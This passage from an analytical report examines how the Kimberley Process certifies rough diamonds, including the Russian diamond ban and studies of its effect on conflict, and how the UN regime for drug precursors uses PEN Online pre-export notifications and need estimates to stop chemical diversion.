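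In 2015 Kimberley Process members replaced the full ban on diamond exports from the Central African Republic with a partial one. Exports could resume from government-controlled "compliant zones" in the west, starting around the town of Berbérati, with a Kimberley Process monitoring team reviewing shipments. This gave miners in peaceful areas a lawful market, but it also let traders launder diamonds without crossing a border. A stone from a rebel-held field could pass as lawful if a dealer in Berbérati recorded it as a local purchase. Members lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024.

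### Prices that make no sense

A certificate gives a shipment's weight and value, and the value can also be false. *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004) reports that the Brazzaville investigators found gem-quality stones declared in Switzerland at an average of 98 US cents a carat, against a market average of $75.90. That average is a crude benchmark because the price of rough diamonds varies enormously with quality, but no mix of gem-quality stones is worth 98 cents a carat. The investigators suspected an attempt to evade taxes and hide revenue.

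From late 2003 most of the shipments went through Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates on their way to Antwerp, to avoid the stricter checks on certificates there. Othmar Wyss, a Swiss official, told the Associated Press that his office had known the diamonds were undervalued and had been uneasy about it. The Swiss had raised the matter with the Kimberley Process, but believed they had no power to turn away stones with correct certificates.

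Under-invoicing often works through two companies with the same owner. For example, a dealer might export 10,000 carats worth $100 a carat to a sister company in a trading hub, but declare them at $60 a carat. The mining country then taxes $600,000 instead of $1 million. The sister company resells the stones at full price and books the other $400,000 as profit in a place with low or no taxes. The declared weight is correct at every stage, so a mass balance doesn't detect the under-invoicing.

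Chaim Even-Zohar, a trader and journalist who wrote a 2004 book on money laundering in the diamond industry, noticed a similar sudden change in American data. The declared value of US rough diamond imports from Russia fell from $580 a carat to $1. Other Facets noted in its review of the book that the same type of anomaly was appearing in the scheme's preliminary statistics.

A value gap is weaker evidence than a weight gap because hubs sort mixed parcels into matched lots that sell for more, and prices move between purchase and sale. Proven under-invoicing usually shows tax evasion, not rebel finance, but it helps investigators identify traders who are prepared to put false figures on official papers. The scheme publishes the data needed to look for such traders, but in the Swiss case nobody at the border thought they could act on it.

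### Russian stones and the missing link

Russia is a full member of the Kimberley Process, so its rough diamonds travel with genuine certificates. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the G7 agreed in December 2023 to ban them despite the certificates. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) puts Russia's earnings from diamonds at about €4 billion a year, including €1.5 billion from imports into the EU.

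The EU banned Russian diamonds in stages. From January 2024 the ban covered diamonds arriving directly from Russia. From March it also covered Russian stones of one carat or more processed in another country, and in September the EU lowered that threshold to half a carat. The first stage was fairly easy to enforce, but the later ones required customs officers to know where a polished stone had been mined.

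Cutting destroys most of the evidence of a diamond's origin. A workshop in Surat might buy Russian, Botswanan and Canadian rough, sort it by size and quality, and polish it in batches. A stone commonly loses half its weight or more, and a large one may become two, so the polished stones no longer match the original parcel in weight or shape. After a few weeks, even the manager may not know which stones were Russian. The Kimberley certificate covered only the rough, and no laboratory test can reliably identify the country of origin.

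The size threshold also lets some Russian stones through because it applies to a stone's weight when it enters the EU. A one-carat Russian rough diamond that loses 55 per cent of its weight in cutting arrives at 0.45 carats and falls outside the ban on processed stones.

The plan was to create a record that would last after the stones were cut. Importers must send rough stones of half a carat or more to the Diamond Office in Antwerp, which suits the role because Belgium handles 99.99 per cent of the EU's rough imports. Officials there physically check the stones, enter them in a registry and issue a G7 certificate, a 35-digit number. According to Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* (2025), the next stage would link this certified rough to the polished diamonds cut from it. An official could then do a mass balance for a single workshop, checking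 whether it had sold more non-Russian polished stones than its certified rough could have yielded.

The EU planned to make full traceability compulsory in September 2024. In June 2024 it postponed the deadline to March 2025, and in February 2025, days before that deadline, it postponed it again to 1 January 2026. The industry had complained that the rules were unclear and that it was not ready. In December 2025 the Commission conceded that countries still had different standards of evidence and that the law needed adjusting. Importers of polished stones could keep using documents, and would sign a new form, the Due Diligence Statement on Diamond Origin.

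The signer declares that the diamonds are not Russian, that "reasonable steps have been taken to verify the declared origin", and that the company has tried not to mix stones of unknown origin with traceable ones. JCK (2025) quotes Ine Tassignon of the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), a trade body, as saying that this is more than form-filling because importers must keep proof and expect spot checks. The proof can be as modest as an email showing that the importer asked the supplier about origin. AWDC's guide for importers, *Quick step-by-step plan*, calls the duty an "effort obligation" and not a "result obligation", so an importer who asked sensible questions has complied even if the supplier lied.

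The statement is stricter than the self-declarations it replaced, and the threat of a spot check should discourage careless importers. But like the industry's warranties, it relies on the supplier's honesty. A dishonest supplier can name Botswana as the origin of Russian diamonds, and a spot check in Antwerp will find emails that support the false claim.

Stones that were outside Russia before the relevant ban are exempt, which is fair to dealers who bought them lawfully but gives anyone holding newer Russian stones a reason to backdate the paperwork. The United States has repeatedly extended a similar waiver. IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* reports that the latest extension, in August 2026, runs to September 2027. The G7 countries have also asked for different levels of proof. When the ban on larger stones took effect in March 2024, the United States required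 only self-certification, according to JCK, while the EU wanted documents.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (Council of the European Union, 2026) wrote the due-diligence statement into law from 24 April 2026. The rules for rough stones are now fairly demanding, with mining countries named on the Kimberley certificate and a G7 certificate also required. For polished stones, a signed statement takes the place of a documented link to the rough stones. *Stricter Rules to Outlaw Russian Diamonds* (Jeffay, 2025) describes the statement as an interim step towards a compulsory digital system, but the regulation set no date for one.

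The EU also has not extended its ban on Russian diamonds to jewellery made in other countries. It had planned to do so from September 2024, but postponed the change indefinitely while it waited for the rest of the G7. Russia mined 31.5 million carats in 2025, according to EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026), and a jeweller outside the EU can still set one of those stones in a ring and legally sell the ring in the EU.

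## Did the Kimberley Process reduce the trade it was aimed at?

The smuggling cases do not settle whether the Kimberley Process worked, because a scheme can miss a lot of smuggling and still reduce a trade. Supporters usually credit it with three results: conflict diamonds became a smaller share of world trade, producer countries exported more diamonds lawfully, and armed conflict declined in diamond areas. The evidence is strongest for lawful exports, although other changes in the same years also increased them. Conflict diamonds became much rarer, but largely because two wars ended. The effect on armed conflict is still uncertain.

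### From 15 per cent to under 1 per cent

Estimates of conflict diamonds' share of the rough diamond trade before the Kimberley Process ranged from about 3 to 15 per cent by value, according to *International Trade* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Nobody could count rebel sales, so analysts often based their estimates on how much rebel-held areas had been able to mine in the past.

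The low estimates of conflict diamonds' share of world trade came from the industry. In 2001 De Beers, long the dominant diamond company, put the share at 4 per cent according to one news article archived by Global Policy Forum, and at 3 per cent according to another. Both figures described the trade at the time, but the industry later used 4 per cent for the peak of the problem in the 1990s. Global Witness' *The Truth About Diamonds* rejects that use, citing UN estimates that UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, exported an average of $700 million of diamonds a year in 1996 and 1997, about 10 per cent of world trade. Global Witness concluded that the total for all rebel groups may have reached 15 per cent.

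The conflict share of the trade also depends on whether it is measured against production or exports. GAO put the world's mine output in 2000 at $7.86 billion and world exports at three times that, because dealers sell the same stones back and forth between countries. Rebel sales of $700 million would be about 9 per cent of that output but only 3 per cent of those exports. Some industry experts also thought that the higher estimates included ordinary smuggling, which need not fund rebels, although Partnership Africa Canada's *The Kimberley Process* (2002) called illicit diamonds the "spawning ground" of conflict diamonds.

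The figure for today is even less well supported. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, a critique the Belgian research group wrote with campaigners, puts conflict diamonds at "allegedly less than 1%" of global trade but gives no calculation. The number is plausible under the official definition. According to IPIS, the scheme has applied the "conflict diamond" label only twice, to stones from Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic. By the figures in Binzel, Fehr and Link's *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (2024), the Central African Republic mined 0.4 per cent of members' average output by value from 2004 to 2013. Even if rebels had sold all of those stones, the conflict share would have stayed under 1 per cent.

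Russia mined 21.8 per cent of the world's diamonds, so counting diamonds that pay for a government's war, as the EU wants to do, would raise conflict diamonds' share from almost nothing to about a fifth. The well-known fall from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent compares the campaigners' highest estimate for the 1990s with a later figure that uses the narrowest definition. Supporters of the scheme start from the 15 per cent, as Carnegie Council's *A Girl's Best Friend* notes, although the industry had insisted on 4 per cent.

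The trade in conflict diamonds did fall, but most of the fall probably happened without the scheme. Mitchell (2012), in *A more formal engagement*, points out that the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had already ended when the scheme began in 2003. Mitchell, who had audited two countries for the Kimberley Process, called its ability to stop diamonds funding rebel groups "largely untested". The scheme did badly in later tests. IPIS says that members stopped only a handful of shipments from Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, while hundreds of thousands of carats got through.

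The scheme may also have hurt rebels by lowering the price they received. Mitchell cites the economists Ian Bannon and Paul Collier, who suggested that it might count as a success even if it only forced rebels to sell at a deep discount. If a smuggler pays a rebel commander $6 million for stones that would fetch $10 million with clean papers, the commander loses 40 per cent of the income even though every stone reaches the market. A former De Beers manager told Mitchell that some prices in Antwerp dropped after the scheme began because people got scared, but Mitchell calls this evidence anecdotal.

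### Sierra Leone's exports

Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from almost nothing to more than $140 million in six years. The figures below come from Mail & Guardian, except the last, which comes from Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamond Industry Annual Review Sierra Leone 2006* (2006).

| Year | Official exports ($ million) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 17 a year | |
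| 1999 | 1.5 | |
| 2000 | 10.3 | UN embargo from July; national certificate introduced |
| 2001 | 26 | UN embargo on Liberian diamonds from May |
| 2002 | 41 | War ends |
| 2003 | 76 | Kimberley Process starts in January; UN embargo ends in June |
| 2004 | 126 | |
| 2005 | Over 140 | |

Sierra Leone's diamond exports grew 27-fold between 1999 and 2002, before the Kimberley Process took effect, but about two-thirds of the dollar growth from 1999 to 2004 came afterward. The effects of the national and international certificates are also hard to separate, since Partnership Africa Canada (2004) describes the national certificate as an experiment that Sierra Leone began at the UN Security Council's urging and then carried into the Kimberley Process.

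Several other changes also discouraged the illicit trade. Conciliation Resources' *West African blood diamonds recognise no borders* reports that "Liberian" diamond exports soared in 2000, when Sierra Leone's rebels were selling stones with the support of Liberia's president, Charles Taylor. The embargo on Liberia closed that route to lawful buyers. Diamond officials also credited better security and the return of people displaced by the war, according to a press summary of Partnership Africa Canada's 2005 review. IPS (2004) quotes another explanation, a cut in the export tariff from 15 to 3 per cent. On a $1 million parcel, that cut reduces the tariff a smuggler avoids from $150,000 to $30,000.

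Few people credited the rise in official exports to tighter control inside Sierra Leone. Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamond Industry* (2005) found that illicit mining and smuggling continued to thrive, and that officials instead praised the Kimberley Process. The process could raise official exports without tighter control because dealers who wanted to sell to other members now needed a certificate from somewhere, and Freetown had become a cheap and safe place to get one. The government knew little more than before about where the stones came from. Some may have been foreign, just as, according to Mitchell, some of Sierra Leone's own stones were getting certificates in Liberia.

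The gain lasted, with Sierra Leone's output averaging $129 million a year from 2004 to 2013, according to Binzel and colleagues' table. But it was probably far from complete. USAID's *Diamond Revenues Benefit Local Communities* estimates that the country's exports in 1999 were worth about $300 million, nearly all of it smuggled. If that rough figure still held in 2005, more than half the trade was still being smuggled. The treasury also gained much less than the export totals suggest. GRID-Arendal's *Government revenue from diamond exports in Sierra Leone* puts the state's income from diamond licences and export taxes at $5.2 million in 2004, about 4 per cent of that year's exports.

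Trade data for many countries also point to a rise in lawful exports. *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (Borsky and Leiter, 2022) estimated the effect of membership with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the cost of trading between them. The data covered trade between pairs of countries from 1996 to 2015, according to *Price Responses of Rwandan Tungsten Exports under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2026). Borsky and Leiter found that the scheme increased trade in rough diamonds, and that low-income exporters fared no differently from others. Where only one of the two partners was a member, the scheme reduced trade from countries with ongoing internal conflicts, as its founders intended.

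These figures cover declared trade, so they rise when diamonds that would have been smuggled are declared instead, even if nobody mines more. GAO found glaring inconsistencies in the statistics from before the scheme, so part of the increase may also reflect better counting, but either way more of the trade was recorded.

### Did armed conflict fall?

Binzel and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the scheme's effect on war. They divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and identified 689 where geology and river courses make alluvial diamonds likely. They used geology because mining records are poor and war changes where people dig. For each year from 1997 to 2013, they noted whether ACLED, a conflict database, reported any battle in each square.

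Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the diamond squares changed with how the others changed over the same years. The equation is

Yᵢₜ = α + Σₖ βₖ(Dᵢ × Pₖ) + φₜ + δᵢ + εᵢₜ

where Yᵢₜ is 1 if square i had a battle in year t and 0 otherwise, Dᵢ marks the diamond squares and Pₖ marks a four-year period. The term φₜ absorbs whatever affected all of Africa in a year, δᵢ absorbs the permanent features of a square, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Each βₖ is then the extra change in the diamond squares, in comparison with 2001.

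From 1997 to 2000, an average of 8.6 per cent of diamond squares had a battle each year, compared with 3.6 per cent of other squares. From 2002 to 2005, the rates were 3.8 and 3.1 per cent. The table gives Binzel and colleagues' main estimates in percentage points, relative to 2001.

| Comparison | 1997–2000 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2009 | 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All squares | −1.1 | −5.5 | −6.5 | −7.2 |
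| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | −1.8 | −2.8 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| Only between squares in the same country | −1.8 | −4.5 | −3.7 | −2.9 |

Binzel and colleagues compared the drop of 5.5 percentage points with the earlier rate of 8.6 per cent and concluded that the scheme more than halved armed conflict in the diamond squares. They ran the same test on squares suitable for small-scale gold mining, which the scheme does not cover, and found no similar change, so a general calming of mining areas is unlikely to explain the result.

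The size of the effect, however, depends heavily on using 2001 as the baseline. Fighting in diamond squares was somewhat worse that year than in the previous four, which makes the later drop look larger. Measured against 1997 to 2000, the drop for all squares in 2002 to 2005 is 4.4 points, still about half. Without Angola and Sierra Leone it is only 1 point, rising to 2.7 points by 2010 to 2013. The gap between 2001 and the earlier years is small enough to be chance, which is why Binzel and colleagues see no earlier trend, but a 1-point effect is also well within the margin of error.

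Another problem is that the decline begins in 2002, when the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended but the scheme was not yet in force. Binzel and colleagues justify the date by noting that governments able to issue certificates were asked in March 2002 to start at once, but a few months of early certificates can hardly have ended two long wars. The comparison with gold can't separate the scheme's effect from that of the UN embargoes on Angolan, Sierra Leonean and Liberian diamonds, because the embargoes did not cover gold either.

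Other studies have found mixed results. Binzel and colleagues report that a 2016 study by Heffernan compared countries with diamonds to a weighted blend of similar countries and found that conflict fell, while a 2017 study by Berman and colleagues found no substantial effect. Neither result is decisive, because Heffernan used country-level data and Berman's team studied industrial mines, where rebels rarely dig.

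Researchers also disagree about whether alluvial diamonds cause wars. Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore (2005), in *A Diamond Curse?*, found a strong link between alluvial deposits and the start of civil wars, but the results were more mixed once they accounted for other causes. Rigterink (2011), in *Diamonds and violence in Africa*, found that higher diamond prices were associated with more violence in countries with deep mines but not in countries with alluvial diamonds. One explanation is that digging gives poor men an alternative to fighting. That result disappeared when Rigterink controlled for other resources, and later studies with more detailed maps did link alluvial mining to violence. Even so, embargoes might take away that alternative, which is a reason for caution. Mitchell reports that miners in Katanga, in the DRC, joined armed groups in 2008 when mineral prices fell and they could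 find no other work.

On this evidence, the Kimberley Process may have made diamond areas somewhat more peaceful, but the claim that it halved the fighting rests mostly on countries where the wars were already ending.

### Why campaign groups left, and what others replied

Global Witness left the Kimberley Process in December 2011, after members allowed diamond exports from Marange. By then, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, it thought the scheme did little more than let governments appear to act. IMPACT, which along with Global Witness had first exposed the trade, left in 2017 after a year intended for reform produced none of the changes it wanted.

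Besides pointing to smuggling, critics argue that a certificate calling a stone conflict-free reassures buyers about abuses it does not cover, so it may be worse than no certificate. IPIS adds that governments want their certificates to be believed, which gives them a reason to hide weaknesses and review one another leniently.

When GAO warned in 2002, before the scheme started, that the plan lacked the necessary controls, the State Department replied that the auditors had overlooked the political achievement and that improvements would have to wait until after the launch. Industry representatives still argue that few natural resources are watched as closely as diamonds. One of the scheme's founders writes in IHRB's *Rough Business* that it worked at first, citing binding national laws, regular peer review and a detailed database of production and trade.

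The defenders are right that the database is useful. Public figures for most major producers exist only from 2004, and without reported exports nobody could have shown that the Republic of Congo was exporting far more diamonds than it mined. Mitchell also credits the scheme with strengthening officials' technical skills and helping governments tax exports. But he doubts that these benefits required a guarantee of origin, because a customs service good enough to collect the tax would have produced most of them.

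Better statistics do not make an individual certificate more accurate, so they do not answer the complaint about false reassurance. But the critics have no proven replacement. IPIS wants companies to trace their own supplies under independent audit, but concedes that such schemes have made uneven and at times disappointing progress.

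## How are shipments of drug precursors checked?

Before drug precursors are shipped, the exporting government sends the importing government a pre-export notification. The importing government can then object while the seller still has the chemicals. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 independent experts in Vienna who monitor compliance with the UN drug treaties, runs the online system for these notifications. A Kimberley certificate travels with the diamonds, so officials in the importing country usually see it only when the parcel arrives.

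### Article 12 and its two tables

The legal basis for checking precursor shipments is article 12 of the 1988 UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. Treaties of 1961 and 1971 covered the drugs themselves, and the 1988 convention added the chemicals used to make them (INCB 2026). Its parties are 191 states and the European Union, so nearly every country that trades in chemicals has accepted the same duties.

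Article 12 covers two lists of chemicals. Table I mainly contains chemicals with a direct role in making a drug, such as ephedrine, a decongestant that traffickers turn into methamphetamine, and acetic anhydride, which converts morphine into heroin. Table II mostly contains common solvents and acids, such as acetone and hydrochloric acid. According to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), the two tables listed 51 chemicals in late 2024. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of UN member states, decides on additions. In March 2024 it voted to add 18 chemicals, and the controls took effect on 3 December.

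The main duties are in four paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What each government must do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Monitor the manufacture and distribution of listed chemicals at home, by whatever measures it thinks appropriate |
| 9 | Monitor international trade with the help of chemical companies, seize chemicals bound for drug laboratories and warn other governments about suspicious shipments |
| 10(a) | Before a Table I chemical leaves the country, send the details to the importing government, if that government has asked for them |
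| 12 | Report every year to INCB on seizures, on unlisted chemicals that traffickers use and on methods of diversion |

Paragraph 8 leaves most of the choice to each government, much as the Kimberley Process does with internal controls. Paragraph 10(a) is more specific, but it requires notice only after the importing government formally requests it. Importing governments can also request notice of Table II chemicals, as Morocco and Viet Nam did in 2024.

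### From India to Kenya

In May 2024 an exporter in India planned to send 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine to a buyer in Kenya. Pseudoephedrine is used in cold remedies and is also a starting material for methamphetamine. India's authority entered the shipment in PEN Online, the notification system that INCB launched in 2006. Only the agencies that governments have put in charge of precursors can use the system. Each notification lists the seller, buyer, chemical, quantity, expected dispatch date and point of entry. The exporting authority also sets a deadline for the importing country to reply.

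The importing authority must then judge whether the order is genuine. It can check whether the buyer exists, holds a licence and has permission for this particular import, and whether a company of its kind could plausibly use the amount ordered. Kenya objected because the buyer had no import permit, and the Indian authorities opened an investigation.

If Kenya had not replied by the deadline, India could have let the shipment go. This default avoids holding up trade, most of which is lawful. But it also lets a shipment proceed whether the importing country's office investigated the buyer and found nothing wrong or never opened the message.

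INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) counts nearly 28,000 shipments in 2024, containing 32,000 tonnes and 5 billion litres of controlled chemicals. *UN drug alert stops shipment*, a UN News article by Mishra, reports more than 34,000 planned shipments for 2025. INCB had already counted about 34,400 notifications in the 12 months to 1 November 2024, so trade probably didn't grow by a fifth. The 2024 shipment figure may leave out shipments that governments notified but never sent.

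Importing authorities have viewed about 85 per cent of the roughly 500,000 notifications sent since 2006, leaving some 75,000 unopened. INCB is particularly concerned about Africa, where some registered authorities rarely or never look at their notifications. Importing authorities checked at most about 85 per cent of the shipments, since an official can open a notification without checking the shipment.

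Importers objected to 8 per cent of notifications in the year to November 2024, up from 5 per cent the year before. Most of the roughly 2,750 objections were for administrative reasons, such as a missing document, and exporters later released the majority of those shipments when no evidence of a crime emerged. The objection rate is therefore a poor measure of how many traffickers the system catches. It also leaves out traffickers who never placed an order because they expected it to be checked.

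Diversion from lawful international trade seems to be uncommon. INCB's *Precursors and chemicals frequently used in the illicit manufacture of narcotic drugs* (2019) described it as low for controlled precursors. Notification is probably part of the reason, but traffickers had also begun to use chemicals outside the tables, so they had less need to divert controlled ones.

### How much does a country need?

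An official in India may not know how much pseudoephedrine Kenya's drug companies use. So in 2006 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs asked governments to estimate their yearly lawful need for ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and two other chemicals used to make amphetamines and ecstasy. INCB publishes the estimates, and exporters can use them as a limit on what they ship to each country.

Suppose a country reports that it needs 1,000 kilograms of ephedrine a year, and exporters have already notified it of shipments totaling 900. A new order for 300 would bring the total to 1,200, so the exporting authority has a reason to ask questions before it releases the goods. INCB makes the same comparison, and when planned shipments approach or exceed a government's estimate, it asks that government to explain.

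The ceiling is not legally binding because the precursor estimates rest on a resolution, which governments can ignore. Under the 1961 treaty, the older estimates for medical drugs do limit what other countries may export. According to UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), that older system works well because it applies to every state, including those that have not joined the treaties.

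The estimates also go out of date. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate, but only 84 had updated or reconfirmed any in the previous year. Some estimates were more than ten years old. Under the instructions in INCB's yearly reporting form, *Form D*, an estimate remains valid until the government sends a new one. Several countries had also reported needs far above what they imported. If a country uses 500 kilograms a year but reports a need for 5,000, a trafficker can order another 4,500 without exceeding the ceiling.

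The larger problem is that the importing government sets its own ceiling, often with figures from the companies that place the orders. Romania's estimate for raw ephedrine rose from 1 tonne in 2021 to more than 8 tonnes in 2022. In 2023, authorities in Czechia, Poland, Romania and Slovakia broke up a criminal group that had made at least 4.7 tonnes of methamphetamine. A Romanian company had supplied the group with medicines designed to make the ephedrine and pseudoephedrine easy to extract. Romania then cut its estimate to zero. INCB suspects that the company's own orders may have pushed up the estimate, and with it the ceiling on imports. An independent estimate, like the one that exposed the Republic of Congo's diamond exports, would avoid this problem.

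### A forged permit and an early email

In January 2024 France notified Libya of a shipment of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The shipment was suspicious because the French seller and the Libyan buyer both appeared to be new to the trade, the quantities were large, and other countries had previously recorded suspicious shipments to Libya. Libya also had no lawful need for either chemical in raw form.

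The Libyan authorities investigated and found that the import permit was forged. They objected in PEN Online before the French deadline, but France had already released the shipment after receiving an email, apparently from an official at Libya's health ministry, confirming that the order was legitimate. The shipment never reached Libya, and there is no record of it leaving the EU. INCB believes that somebody diverted it within the EU, where sales between member states do not count as international trade and so need no notification.

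In this case, the correct answer arrived through PEN Online in time. The mistake was to accept an answer sent by another route, which a trafficker could fake much more easily than a reply inside a system open only to government agencies. An exporter could avoid this mistake by refusing to release goods early based on a message from outside the system. This rule would delay some lawful shipments, but only until the deadline.

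Medicines are another gap in these checks. The 1988 convention covers raw ephedrine and pseudoephedrine but not tablets that contain them, so governments do not consistently notify each other about tablet shipments. INCB has urged governments to treat tablets like the raw chemicals. Governments reported seizing nearly 1.8 tonnes of pseudoephedrine medicines in 2023, more than four times as much as in 2018.

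A manufacturer can also use medicines to hide a theft of the raw chemical. In 2023 Indian authorities reported a case involving 3.96 million capsules bound for South Sudan. Each was supposed to contain 120 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, but laboratory tests on samples found none. The authorities arrested the director of the company that made them and accused him of diverting 475 kilograms of the chemical by leaving it out of the capsules. That is exactly the amount that the full batch should have contained:

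3,960,000 × 0.00012 kg = 475.2 kg

The company's accounts could have passed a mass balance because they showed every kilogram going into capsules, so only a chemical test could reveal the fraud.

### Chemicals that are not on the tables

The treaty does not require notice of unlisted chemicals. These include designer precursors, which are closely related to a controlled chemical but made to fall outside the tables, and ordinary industrial goods that governments would struggle to control more strictly. In October 2022 INCB opened a second notification system for unlisted chemicals, PEN Online Light, which governments use voluntarily. INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* describes a watch list, visible only to governments, of unlisted chemicals known to be used in drug manufacture.

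By November 2024, 15 exporting governments had sent almost 1,700 notifications through PEN Online Light to 66 countries and territories. The total reached 2,400 by July 2025, compared with more than 30,000 a year in the main system. Importers objected to about 13 per cent of the early notifications, mostly those for caustic soda, acetic acid and GBL, an industrial solvent that the body converts into the sedative GHB. Exporters also notified these chemicals most often, so the objections are not evidence that they were especially risky.

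An objection has less effect here, because an exporting government may have no legal power to stop a shipment of an unlisted chemical. But the importing country at least learns from the notification that the chemical is coming and who ordered it. Police and other agencies can also use PEN Online Light, which helps because a company that trades only in unlisted chemicals may not appear in the precursor authority's files.

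Officers use INCB's third system, the Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS), to share details of incidents after they happen, including seizures, suspicious shipments, illegal laboratories and, more recently, sites where traffickers dump chemical waste. If a customs officer in one country finds a drum with a false label, an investigator elsewhere may recognise the sender or the method. By November 2024, PICS had more than 700 active users in 130 countries and territories, and they had reported over 4,800 incidents since 2012.

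The more than 500 incidents reported the previous year involved 147 substances, of which only 18 were under international control. This is good evidence that traffickers use many chemicals outside the tables, but a poor guide to how much of each they use, because the numbers depend on who reports. For example, of 130 incidents involving equipment that year, 109 were interceptions of pill presses and similar machines by US border officers. Reports of unlisted chemicals are still useful, since the Commission has later added some of them to the tables.

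### Three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor

One of the 18 chemicals the Commission added in 2024 was 1-boc-4-piperidone, which traffickers use to make fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid. In March 2025, three months after the control took effect, authorities used PEN Online to stop the diversion of three tonnes of it. The UN Information Service reports an estimate that this amount could have produced between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl. Mishra converts that into 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of about 2 milligrams each.

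If the seller had shipped the chemical in November 2024, the treaty would not have required a notification, and the importing government might never have heard of the order. PEN Online could help only because the Commission had already listed the chemical.

Neither UN account names the countries involved or explains what made officials suspicious, so it is unclear whether the buyer was fictitious, the quantity implausible or a permit missing. The number of doses is correct only if traffickers would have turned the whole shipment into fentanyl, and they may have found another supplier. Still, three tonnes is a very large amount of a chemical this potent, and officials stopped the shipment with only a message and a reply.

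### Who asks, who answers and who reports

By 1 November 2024, 122 governments had formally asked for pre-export notifications. INCB names 43 countries that had not, most of them in Africa and Oceania. Exporters often notify such countries anyway. In the year to November 2024, notifications for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine covered shipments to 179 countries and territories, far more than had asked. Without a request, though, notification depends on the exporter's goodwill, and a trafficker may look for the exporter least willing to notify.

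Countries also need an authority to receive notifications. Thirteen countries had not given INCB full information about an authority responsible for precursors. Nine of them, including Angola, Mozambique and South Sudan, had named none, while four, including Liberia, had an authority but had not specified its responsibilities. Other countries had three or more authorities with unclear or overlapping roles, which can be nearly as bad if each assumes another will reply.

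The yearly reports under paragraph 12 are even less complete. Only 81 of the 191 parties sent theirs by the deadline of 30 June 2024. The number rose to 115 by November, but 26 parties had not reported for at least ten years. Many of the countries that did not report are small islands with little chemical trade, but Nigeria, which had the fourth-largest planned imports of ephedrine, had not reported for 2023 either. Only 33 of the reports received described how traffickers had diverted or made their chemicals.

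Countries can still check shipments when their reports are late. Some 145 countries used PEN Online almost daily, including many whose reports were overdue. But late reports make it harder for INCB to spot new methods and warn other governments about them. The EU and its members also warned, in the Council of the European Union's *EU Statement on agenda item 5(c)* (2026), that INCB's "increasingly critical financial situation" was putting its work at risk.

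### When silence means no

Some exporting governments no longer treat an importing country's silence as consent. In May 2024 China extended its requirement for a letter of non-objection to 24 unlisted chemicals exported to certain countries. If the responsible office in the importing country doesn't reply, the shipment waits instead of going ahead.

China also requires its own export permits, but only for some destinations. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) reports that exporters now need a permit to send any of 18 chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada, or any of 41 to Myanmar, Laos or Afghanistan. The controls on the latest two chemicals took effect on 22 September 2026, the day they were announced, whereas the Commission's 2024 additions took effect almost nine months after the vote.

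Diplomacy seems to have driven much of China's expansion of these controls. Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the North American list covered 13 chemicals in November 2025 and 16 in May 2026, and that both changes followed meetings between the two presidents. The September additions came days before another meeting. If relations worsen, a government can withdraw controls it added as part of a bargain more easily than it can withdraw from a treaty.

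Permits tied to a destination also give traffickers a reason to lie about the destination. A Mexican buyer could order through a company in a country on neither list, which would then send the chemicals on. If that country had asked for notice of Table I chemicals, China would still have to notify it, and an attentive authority there could catch the order. If the chemical was unlisted, or nobody opened the notice, the shipment would probably go through.

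## What did traffickers do once precursors were controlled?

Traffickers moved to sources that the controls did not cover. When governments began checking exports, traffickers bought chemicals inside a single country, or bought medicines that contained them. When those became harder to get, chemists made similar chemicals that were not listed. The sequence varies from drug to drug, and all of these methods are still used. The order for a supposed Libyan buyer that France entered in PEN Online in January 2024 was probably an attempt at the oldest method, diverting exports.

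### From export orders to pharmacy shelves

A seller who ships within one country sends no pre-export notification. INCB reports that most seized potassium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, comes from the country where police seize it.

Within a country, authorities depend on honest firms to report suspicious orders. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), 16 EU member states received 324 such reports in 2023. Three of those states received about two-thirds of the reports, and seven other member states recorded none. That year, authorities made about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors (those with ordinary lawful uses). Even if every report had led to a separate seizure, firms would have flagged only about one seizure in six.

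Medicines were another domestic source of precursors. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) describes their use in the Czech Republic, which had 264 of the 300 methamphetamine laboratories that EU countries reported in 2017. In 2007 and 2008, producers usually bought cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine from local pharmacies. The government tightened the rules in stages from 2009, and producers began bringing in the same kinds of medicine from abroad, mainly from neighbouring countries.

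Precursor controls also affect people who just have a cold. In April 2024 New Zealand relaxed its rules to let pharmacists sell pseudoephedrine cold medicines without a prescription again, if they record the buyer's name and address. It left its border restrictions on the chemical unchanged. In 2023 Egypt's drug regulator instead threatened to temporarily close pharmacies that broke its instructions on selling such medicines.

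### Chemicals made to fall outside the list

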